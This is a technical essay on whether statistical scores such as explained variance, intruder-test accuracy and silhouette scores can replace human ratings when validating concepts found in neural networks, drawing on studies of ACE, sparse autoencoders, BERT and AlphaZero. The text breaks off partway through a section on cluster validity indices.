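# Can statistical criteria replace human judgment in validating concepts found in neural networks?

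## What it means for a concept found in a neural network to be valid

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for the input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word) when the input is text. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Training shapes the numbers, but nobody assigns them a meaning, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. Much of their work involves searching activations for concepts, which are candidate units of meaning such as "police logo" in an image classifier or "apostrophe" in a language model.

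Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers therefore use algorithms to search for groups of activations, or for directions in activation space, but these return far more candidate concepts than anyone can read. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a separate extractor on every layer of seven language models. One of those models has 64 layers with about 80,000 candidate concepts each, or more than five million in total. At one minute per concept, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need over forty years to look at them all.

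Somebody has to decide which of these candidate concepts to believe. A statistical criterion would make the decision easy, since one could compute a number for every candidate and keep those above a threshold. Whether that number can replace a person's judgment depends on what we claim when we call a concept valid, which is easier to see once we know how the candidates arise.

### Concepts as clusters

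Inputs that a network treats alike tend to lie close together in activation space, so a tight group of points may mark a concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ACE based on this idea. They ran it on Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 100 of those classes.

For each class, ACE takes 50 photographs and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the large segments capture whole objects and the small ones capture textures. A class such as "police van" yields about 7,000 segments. ACE pads each segment with grey, enlarges it to full photograph size, feeds it to the network and records the activation at one late layer. The k-means algorithm then sorts these activations into 25 clusters. It places 25 centres, assigns every point to the nearest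 centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and drops the rest as outliers.

Next come the discard rules. A cluster survives if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its segments come from more than half of the photographs;
- its segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and it has more segments than there are photographs;
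- it has more than twice as many segments as there are photographs.

The segment counts must refer to the cluster before trimming, since 40 segments can't outnumber 50 photographs. The rules are meant to exclude clusters that form by accident. For example, many patches of the same lawn in one photograph form a tight cluster, but the lawn has nothing to do with police vans in general. ACE then ranks the remaining clusters by an importance score called TCAV, which is the share of the class's photographs whose score for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly in the concept's direction.

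Some of ACE's results reflect the procedure more than the network. When Ghorbani and colleagues tried another clustering algorithm, Affinity Propagation, they typically got 30 to 70 clusters, which they then had to merge. The enlarging step also affects the results, because it lets ACE put a small car window and a large one into the same concept. This helps in street scenes, but Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, object that in factory inspection the size of a hole can decide whether it is a defect, and that ACE removes this difference in size.

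### Concepts as latents

The second route, now the more common one for language models, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large set. The encoder takes an activation *x* and computes a strength for every unit. The decoder adds up the units' directions, weighted by those strengths, to get an approximation of *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

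Here σ is a function that sets weak responses to zero, and each column of the decoder matrix is one direction in activation space. A unit together with its direction is a latent. There are many more latents than dimensions in *x*. With so many to choose from, a good copy would be easy to get by switching on a great number of them at once, so the training loss charges for each one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

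The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L0, is the number of active latents, and λ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Training can't use a count directly because it has no useful slope, so early SAEs penalised the sum of the strengths instead, which also made every strength too small. Newer designs use other workarounds. The *Qwen-Scope* extractors keep the 50 or 100 strongest latents for each token and set the others to zero.

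Two numbers usually describe the result. Average L0 gives the number of latents active on a typical token. Explained variance gives the quality of the copy:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from their mean and the SAE's average squared error is 20, it explains 80% of the variance. The two numbers only make sense together, because a looser limit on active latents makes copying easier.

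Even when explained variance is high, it can largely miss differences that affect the model's output. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on small Qwen3 models with target L0 values of 80 and 160. The change had little effect on explained variance, but when they replaced the real activations in the running model with the SAEs' reconstructions, the model generally predicted text better with the larger L0. Explained variance also measures the whole set of latents together, so it can't show whether any particular latent represents a valid concept.

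Individual latents can be very readable. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires mostly on apostrophes. Removing it lowered the model's prediction of the letter "s" more than any other prediction. But the training loss rewards only a compact copy of the model's activations, so readable latents are a hoped-for by-product. For this reason, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, reserves "latent" for what the SAE learned and "feature" for whatever the language model itself may represent.

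### Three claims in one word

To call a concept real, or valid, can mean at least three things.

A concept can be valid in the sense that it is *present*, meaning that the activations have this structure and another extraction with a different random seed or data sample would find it again. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a strong version of this claim, that a fixed set of features underlies a model's representations and larger SAEs recover more of them. In their tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features found by SAEs with about 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Finding these matches doesn't require anyone to understand the features.

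Validity can mean that the concept is *understandable*: people who look at its examples see what they have in common, and see the same thing. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural human description, so a network can contain a concept that people do not understand. Räz (2023) points out in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that a set of examples never fixes a single meaning. A person looking at the image regions that excite a neuron may see an aeroplane, while the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Because every example fits both readings, a concept can look perfectly clear and still be misnamed.

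Finally, validity can mean that the model *uses* the concept, meaning that changing the concept's activation changes the output. A person may not expect the concepts a model uses. For "basketball", the most important concept ACE found was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48.

Some of the claims can be true of a concept while others are false. For example, suppose a network sorts e-mail into spam and genuine mail, and an extractor returns three candidate concepts.

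- Candidate A groups the same few thousand messages in every run, but no reader can say what they share, and deleting A from the activations changes no verdict. A is present and nothing more.
- Candidate B is a tidy set of invoices that any reader can name at once. It came from an arbitrary cut through a continuous cloud of business mail; the next run cuts elsewhere, and no verdict depends on it. B is only understandable.
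- Candidate C is a jumble of greetings, currency signs and blank lines that no other run returns. Its direction happens to lean towards the one that separates spam from genuine mail, so deleting it flips hundreds of verdicts. C is used, though nobody can read it or find it twice.

Researchers who survey the field make similar distinctions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and distinguish between whether a structure has been recovered, what a latent means, and what part it plays in the model's own computation. They add a fourth outcome, usefulness for a practical task, since a latent can be useful even when the account of what it does inside the model is wrong. Barez and colleagues likewise list stability, human interpretability and causal validity as separate dimensions of evaluation, along with two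 others, how accurately and how fully an explanation accounts for a behaviour. They hold that no single dimension is enough.

### Where the evidence comes from

An internal criterion is a score computed from the activations and the extracted concepts alone, without human labels or ratings. Examples include explained variance, average L0, and the silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

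Other evidence has to come from external labels, human ratings or interventions. An external label is a tag that people attached to the inputs beforehand, such as "contains a wheel". A researcher can check whether a concept fires where the tag applies. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat this check as a comparison between the set of inputs that fall under the human concept and the set that the model groups together. A human rating is a person's judgment of the extracted concept, given as a score, a name or success at a recognition task. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation to see what else changes. When He and colleagues put copied activations back into the model, they were intervening, even though the result was a single number and involved no human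 ratings.

Internal criteria require almost no effort per concept, they apply in exactly the same way to the five-millionth candidate as to the first, and one well-chosen picture cannot bias the result. But by definition they use only activations, which contain no information about what people find understandable and do not show on their own what later layers do with them. An internal criterion can therefore measure directly whether a concept is present and can only predict whether it is understandable or used. Such a prediction might be very good, but only a comparison with ratings or interventions can show whether it is.

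McDougall and colleagues write that there is "no consensus" on a reliable measure of the quality of an SAE or its latents. For their own release, they had a language model, rather than human raters, grade the latents. The grader uses knowledge of human language from outside the activations, so this procedure is not an internal criterion even though it needs no people.

### What ACE's filters left for people to check

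ACE's discard rules were already internal criteria. They need only the cluster assignments and a record of which photograph each segment came from, so nobody has to look at the images. Ghorbani and colleagues still tested the resulting concepts on people. In the first experiment, 30 participants had to pick the one image out of six that did not belong. On average they answered 14.9 of 15 questions correctly (99%) for ACE's concepts and 14.6 of 15 (97%) for hand-labelled concepts. In a second experiment, also with 30 participants, people compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% of them gave the most common word or a synonym. For one set of images, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

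These are good results for an unsupervised method, and they support the claim that its concepts are understandable. But the intruder scores are so close to perfect that they would barely differ between a good concept and a slightly better one. The lower agreement on names fits Räz's point that people who see at once that some images belong together agree much less on what the images show. The experiments also provide little evidence about the discard rules, because participants rated only concepts that ACE had returned. Without ratings of the rejected clusters, we cannot tell whether the rules removed all the bad ones or only some.

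To test whether the network used the concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the segments belonging to the five most important concepts from 1,000 validation images. The network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. They found some incoherent concepts, but never among the five most important for any class. They also found apparent duplicates. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high importance scores, although a person would call them all ocean. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether they should be combined into one concept.

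## How people judge concepts, and what a replacement would have to match

People almost always spotted the image that did not belong to an ACE concept, but they agreed much less on what to call the concept. Both tasks used the output of the same method, so saying that a statistic "agrees with human judgment" means little unless we know which task people did.

### Rating tasks and their chance levels

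| Task | What the rater does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on a scale | Scores how coherent some examples look, or how well a description fits them | No fixed level |
| Naming | Writes a word or phrase for what the examples share | No fixed level |
| Intruder test | Picks the one example that does not belong | 1 divided by the number of examples |
| Two-alternative forced choice | Studies reference images, then picks which of two new images goes with them | 50% |
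| Predicting the model's output | Guesses the model's answers to new inputs after studying explained examples | Share of the model's most common answer |

Ratings and names are easy to collect, but there is no correct answer to check them against. In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) argue that naming stays subjective even when averaged over several people. A rating also depends on which examples the rater sees. Most studies show raters a description and only the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly, then ask how well the two match. Suppose the top ten images for a neuron all show golden retrievers and the description is "dog". Raters will call the match excellent even if the neuron ignores every other breed.

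To avoid this, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers mark which images contained what a neuron's description named (*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*). They drew the images from the neuron's whole range of activations and estimated the correlation between the marks and the activations. The best of five description methods averaged a correlation of only about 0.19 over 200 neurons in two image classifiers.

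In the intruder test, raters pick the passage that doesn't belong, so their answers are either right or wrong and they don't have to put the concept into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used five passages of 32 tokens each. Four contained tokens on which a given latent fired, and the fifth activated other latents but not this one. The four all came from the same randomly chosen tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, so weak firings counted as much as strong ones. On 56 latents from a small language model, human accuracy averaged 65%, against 20% for guessing, and rose to 78% for the strongest firings. Accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on about one in seven.

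Judging a single latent requires a pass mark, and a sensible one depends on the number of trials. Someone who guesses on ten five-way trials gets at least five right about 3% of the time, so about 330 of 10,000 meaningless latents would reach 50% by luck. With 24 trials, the chance of reaching 50% by guessing drops below 0.1%. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the test to a model of protein structure, sets its pass mark at 50% for this reason, with at least 24 trials per latent.

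The usual task for image networks is the two-alternative forced choice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly excite one unit of an image classifier, then asked them to pick which of two new photographs also excites it. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised by an algorithm to excite the unit. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants' opinions of how interpretable the synthetic images were varied widely, so a rating scale would not have shown how well most of them could use those images to choose correctly.

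Scores on this task depend heavily on how the wrong option is chosen. Borowski and colleagues took their two photographs from the extremes of activation, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that a random pair would be a different test. Laina and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on 3,000 clusters of photographs from each of two networks trained without labels. When the wrong option was a random photograph from outside the cluster, accuracy was between 94% and 100%, except for the clusters that mixed the most object classes. When it came from the most similar other cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. People could see that the images in a cluster belonged together, but often could not see why the algorithm had separated them from the most similar cluster. ACE's three kinds of ocean surface raise the same difficulty.

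Laina and colleagues also found a way to test whether a description is right. They repeated the task with a short text in place of the reference images. With descriptions written by people, accuracy stayed between 94% and 99% for all but the most mixed clusters. For the most mixed clusters from one of the networks, accuracy rose from 72% to 84%, because a phrase such as "low quality photo" conveyed more than a few example images did.

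All these tasks concern what activates a concept. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) adds an intervention, in which participants see two copies of an image, each with a different region covered, and judge which cover changes a unit's activation less. A further task is to predict the model's output. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) adapts this task to concepts. The rater first reads a description of the task and of the concepts that matter for each class, then studies examples with the model's answers and the concepts behind them, and finally predicts the model's answers to new examples without help. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's answers, including its mistakes. If the model gives the same answer 70% of the time, a rater who always repeats it scores 70%, so scores should be compared with those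 of a rater who saw no concepts. The score applies to the whole set of concepts, with their labels and importance values, so it cannot be used to accept or reject a single concept. Such studies need so many participants that Poché and colleagues used language models in place of people.

### Why agreement between raters sets a ceiling

If two people give the same concept different scores, no automatic score can match both. Classical test theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing, turns this into a limit on correlation. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives it for essay marks, and the reasoning carries over to concepts. Write the score that rater *j* gives to concept *i* as a true score plus an error, where the true score is what an endless supply of raters would give on average:

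$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Let *Y* be the mean over the raters in the study. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between concepts:

$$\rho_Y = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Now take a perfect automatic score, equal to *T* for every concept. The errors are unrelated to *T*, so its covariance with *Y* is simply Var(*T*). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation that any automatic score can be expected to reach:

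$$r_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}} = \sqrt{\rho_Y}$$

Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1 and each rater adds errors with a variance of 1. One rater then has a reliability of 0.5, and the ceiling is 0.71. Averaging four raters cuts the error variance to 0.25, which raises the reliability to 0.8 and the ceiling to 0.89. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a steeper rise in the ceiling for ratings of how safe a street looks, from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. The classifier in that study reached a correlation of 0.26 where the ceiling was 0.74, so rater noise alone does not explain its poor result.

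Researchers usually estimate reliability with the intraclass correlation. *SCRIBE* (2026) defines its single-rater form as the expected correlation between two individual raters, and its *n*-rater form as the expected correlation between the means of two separate groups of *n* raters. With eight raters per item, the study's reliability was 0.72 to 0.84, so the ceiling is between 0.85 and 0.92. Shuffling the ratings across items almost always gave values below 0.13, which provides the chance level that a rating scale otherwise lacks.

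The standard formulas assume that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of disagreement. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) drops both assumptions by estimating the noise separately for each item and subtracting the average noise from the total variance. The method needs at least three ratings per item and about 50 items. Having many ratings doesn't guarantee a high ceiling. In one of Cumlin's examples, a set of 20,100 speech clips with about 18 quality ratings each, the means of two halves of the ratings correlated at only about 0.3.

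Uto shows that the correlation between two people is too low a ceiling for a machine's score. In the example above, two raters correlate with each other at 0.5, while a perfect score correlates with their mean at 0.82. A machine as error-prone as a human rater would correlate with that mean at 0.58. This is higher than the correlation between the two raters, even though the machine is no better than a person, because the mean of two ratings contains less noise than a single rating.

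Paulo and Belrose report a correlation of 0.87 between two people on the intruder test. If this is the reliability of a single rater, the ceiling would be 0.93, though the correlation comes from 40 latents with three to five trials each. The automatic score may also be noisy, for instance if it changes with the random seed. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by using the square root of the product of the two reliabilities as the ceiling. If the reliability is 0.8 for the people and 0.6 for the automatic score, the ceiling is 0.69.

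Reliability also depends on which concepts are in the study, because Var(*T*) is the spread of their true scores. In the ACE intruder test, almost every concept was easy, so even an excellent automatic score could hardly correlate with the results. The task also affects reliability. Laina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. For one group of clusters, alpha was 1.00 when the wrong option was random and 0.21 when it came from the neighbouring cluster.

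### What a good correlation can hide

A criterion close to the ceiling can still make too many mistakes for its intended use. *Beyond correlation* (2024) warns that an overall correlation between human and machine labels can hide important discrepancies in the machine labels.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 10,000 latents, and people would accept 6,000 of them if they reviewed them all. A criterion passes 85% of the latents people would accept and 30% of those they would reject.

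| | People would accept | People would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion passes | 5,100 | 1,200 | 6,300 |
| Criterion rejects | 900 | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The criterion agrees with human judgment on 79% of the latents, and the correlation between the two is 0.56. But of the 6,300 latents that pass the criterion, 1,200 (19%) should have failed. This may not matter to someone comparing two extractors, provided the criterion errs equally on both. Someone who picks one passing latent to explain a model's decision, however, has almost a one in five chance of picking a bad one.

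The 19% also doesn't transfer to another extractor. If people would accept only 1,000 of the 10,000 latents, the same criterion would pass 850 good ones and 2,700 bad ones, so 76% of the latents it passed would be bad. A study that validates a criterion on one set of concepts should therefore report separately how often the criterion passes good concepts and how often it passes bad ones. Users also need to know roughly how common good concepts are in their own set.

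Statisticians have proposed formal rules for when a machine may replace a human rater. They wrote the rules for language models that label data, but the logic suits any criterion that gives the same kind of verdict as the raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the machine with each human annotator in turn, making some allowance for the machine's lower cost. The machine may replace the annotators if it wins by a statistically significant margin against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adds the machine to the human panel and checks that the mixed panel agrees about as well as an all-human one, which often takes only around 100 rated items. If the people barely agree among themselves, passing this test doesn't show that the labels contain any useful signal. The test also cannot detect errors that the machine shares with the people.

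### When the human verdict is wrong

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documents human errors of this kind. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed sentences from four collections to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They then looked at the ten sentences from each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A reader who had seen only one of these lists would have confidently given the neuron a name that did not fit another list.

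Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons had on average 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a neuron's top ten, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or a random draw from the collection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws.

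Part of the explanation is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, where sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things. The most extreme sentences in any direction therefore often come from one neighbourhood at the edge of the collection, and they resemble each other whatever the direction represents in the network. The annotators mostly saw a real resemblance but wrongly concluded that the neuron represented it.

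Some of the patterns may also have depended on who was looking. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25 directions. On the random draws, the two annotators disagreed 38% of the time about whether there was any pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. They checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections. Later papers have drawn different lessons. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the illusion to neurons that respond to several unrelated things. If so, each reading of neuron 221 could be partly right. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that a consistent pattern is more meaningful when the examples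 come from a very mixed body of text, but concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron peaks on only one kind of text.

The remedy is to show raters examples from several sources and from the whole range of activation. Replacing the raters with a statistic would not help by itself. Ten Quora questions about songs lie close together in activation space, so they would also score well on a measure of how tightly examples cluster.

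Human studies in this field also tend to be small, and their raters are often not independent. Borowski and colleagues had 10 participants in one experiment and 23 in the other. Paulo and Belrose ran 10 to 20 trials of the intruder test for most latents. They found that about one in seven latents scored below 30%, but that was only about eight of 56, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. They also did the test themselves. Authors who rate their own latents know what such latents usually look like, which may make them better at the task than other people and more likely to give similar answers.

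Crowd workers are independent, but they make more mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% on concepts as simple as "lizard", which makes the workers' labels unreliable for rare concepts. If 10 images out of 1,000 show a lizard, a worker with that error rate correctly marks about 9 of them but also marks about 129 images that contain no lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost to 72 cents for each neuron and description by choosing the images carefully and weighing the workers' answers against a second network's prediction. At that price, evaluating the five million candidates in *Qwen-Scope* once would still cost about $3.6 million.

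### Concepts that people do not yet have

A network may use a concept that no human has learned, and more raters and better samples would not solve this problem. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

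AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along weaker ones, and searched for a direction that was consistently more active along the preferred one. They favoured directions with few non-zero entries to keep each concept minimal. Some of the many candidates this produced captured familiar ideas or applied to only one position. They then used two filters, neither of which involved a person.

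The first filter tested teachability. For each concept, Schut and colleagues collected positions in which it guided AlphaZero's plan. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, one that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should make the student improve faster than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games would. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 175 of every 10,000 candidates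 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on 13 of the surviving concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

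Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the evidence is thin. Each concept had only about four puzzles before and four after, so differences in difficulty could change a score a lot. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues could have tested this by giving some of them unrelated AlphaZero positions to study, as they did with the student network.

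Still, the result weakens the case for human ratings as the final standard. One grandmaster called a plan "not natural", and Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what united the puzzles for one of the concepts. Such a concept would probably have failed a quick rating or naming task, yet the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two. People may need a chance to learn a concept before they can understand it, and the usual tasks leave little time for that.

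Human concepts may also fit a network worst where its most important computation happens. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. A criterion tuned to match human ratings could therefore favour the early layers for the wrong reason, although this result doesn't prove that the deeper layers contain better concepts of their own.

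People are still needed to judge whether a concept is understandable. Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard for interpretability, and it is hard to see what else could be the standard for understandability. A human rating is only indirect evidence that a concept is present or that the model uses it, so disagreement with human ratings on those claims doesn't by itself count against a criterion.

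### Rating a sample and scoring the rest

Often nobody needs a verdict on every latent. A researcher who wants to know what share of an extractor's latents people would accept can combine a cheap score for all of them with human ratings for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. For an average, it amounts to what survey statisticians call the difference estimator:

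$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the automatic verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and *Y* is the human verdict. The first term is the automatic pass rate over the large set of *N* latents. The second is the average amount by which the automatic verdict exceeds the human one in a random sample of *n* latents. Subtracting it removes the criterion's bias, whatever the cause.

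In the invented example the criterion passes 63% of the 10,000 latents. Suppose people rate a random sample of 500, in which the criterion passes 315 and people accept 300. The mean difference is 15/500, or 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 60%, the true share. A real sample would miss by a little, and the 95% confidence interval shows by how much:

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

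The σ² terms are the variances of *f* − *Y* and of *f*. With the example's error rates, the interval extends about 4.1 points either side of the estimate. The 500 human ratings alone would give 4.3 points, so this criterion barely narrows the interval. Its wrong passes and wrong rejections largely cancel in the average, but both add to the variance. A criterion that passed 95% of good latents and 5% of bad ones would shrink the interval to about 2.2 points either side. Achieving that with human ratings alone would take more than 1,900 of them.

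A poor enough criterion makes the interval wider than the ratings alone would. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the automatic verdicts by a weight set from the data. With a weight of 0 the criterion has no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best weight is a little over one half, and the interval narrows to about 3.6 points.

The guarantee depends on the sample being random. If researchers rate only the latents that caught their attention, the mean difference in that sample isn't a reliable estimate for the rest. The method also corrects towards the human verdict, so if the BERT illusion misleads the raters, the corrected figure will reflect their mistake.

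The method corrects an average. The same 500 ratings would also show roughly how often a pass is wrong (about 60 of the 315 passes, or 19%), but they would identify the bad latents only within the sample. Among the other 9,500 latents, more than a thousand bad ones would still pass, with nothing to distinguish them from the good ones.

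## Silhouette scores and other measures of cluster quality

Statisticians had to choose between rival groupings of data long before anyone searched neural networks for concepts. They devised dozens of scores for this, called cluster validity indices, which are computed from only the data and the grouping. Because methods such as ACE return clusters of activations, these indices are obvious candidates for validating their results automatically. The best known is the silhouette score, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s.

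### The silhouette score by hand

Take one point in a clustering. Let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster. Then compute its average distance to the points of each other cluster, and let *b* be the smallest of these averages. The point's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A silhouette value near 1 means the point lies much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A value near 0 means it lies near the border between two clusters, and a negative value means some other cluster is closer on average. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The mean over all points scores the whole clustering, and the mean over one cluster's points can be used to score a single candidate concept.

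The points (0,0), (0,1), (10,0) and (10,1) are the corners of a long, flat rectangle. A left-right split puts the two left points in one cluster and the two right points in the other. For the point (0,0), *a* is 1, the distance to (0,1). The distances to the other two points are 10 and 10.05, so their mean, *b*, is 10.02 and the silhouette is (10.02 − 1)/10.02, or about 0.90. The other three points have the same value by symmetry.

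A top-bottom split pairs (0,0) with (10,0) instead. Then *a* is 10, *b* is the average of 1 and 10.05, or 5.52, and the silhouette is (5.52 − 10)/10, or about −0.45. The left-right split scores much higher.

If the first coordinate was in millimetres, however, converting it to centimetres turns every 10 into a 1 and the rectangle into a square. For either split, *a* is now 1 and *b* is the average of 1 and 1.41, so both splits score about 0.17. The score no longer gives a reason to choose one grouping over the other, even though the four objects are the same.

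The silhouette depends on the scale of one coordinate relative to another. Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change it, because it is a ratio. The usual remedy is to standardise, which means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In this example the standard deviations are 5 and 0.5, so standardising produces a square and removes the preference for the left-right split. Hennig (2015) describes the general problem with this remedy in *Clustering strategy and method selection*. A variable may have a large spread because it separates the clusters well, and standardising then shrinks that spread.

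Leaving the data unstandardised is also a choice. If one variable has values around 1,000 and another has values between 0 and 1, the larger one determines the clusters regardless of the other. Sometimes a difference in spread should affect the clustering. Hennig imagines a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 10, where almost everyone answers some items between 4 and 7. If the narrow range means that people found those items uninteresting, the items should have less influence, and standardising would wrongly give them more. On this view, no dataset has a single true measure of dissimilarity, because the right measure depends on what the researcher means by "similar".

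The silhouette score also depends on the formula for distance. *Canonical Correlation Patterns for Validating Clustering of Multivariate Time Series* (Degen, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) compared several formulas on data that describe how strongly pairs of measurements vary together. The silhouette worked best with a distance that raises each coordinate difference to the fifth power, adds the results and takes the fifth root. This gives much more weight to the largest difference than ordinary distance, which uses squares. Degen and colleagues could identify the best formula only because they used synthetic data with known clusters, which someone with unlabelled activations doesn't have.

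### Four other indices

Most other indices also compare the spread within clusters with the distance between them, but they measure these differently. Chicco, Campagner and colleagues (2025) give the standard definitions in *The Silhouette coefficient and the Davies-Bouldin index are more informative*.

The Davies-Bouldin index uses cluster centres. Let *S*ᵢ be the average distance from the points of cluster *i* to its centre, and let *M*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the centres of clusters *i* and *j*. For each of the *K* clusters, the index takes the neighbour that is hardest to tell apart from it, then averages:

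$$DB = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j \neq i}\frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

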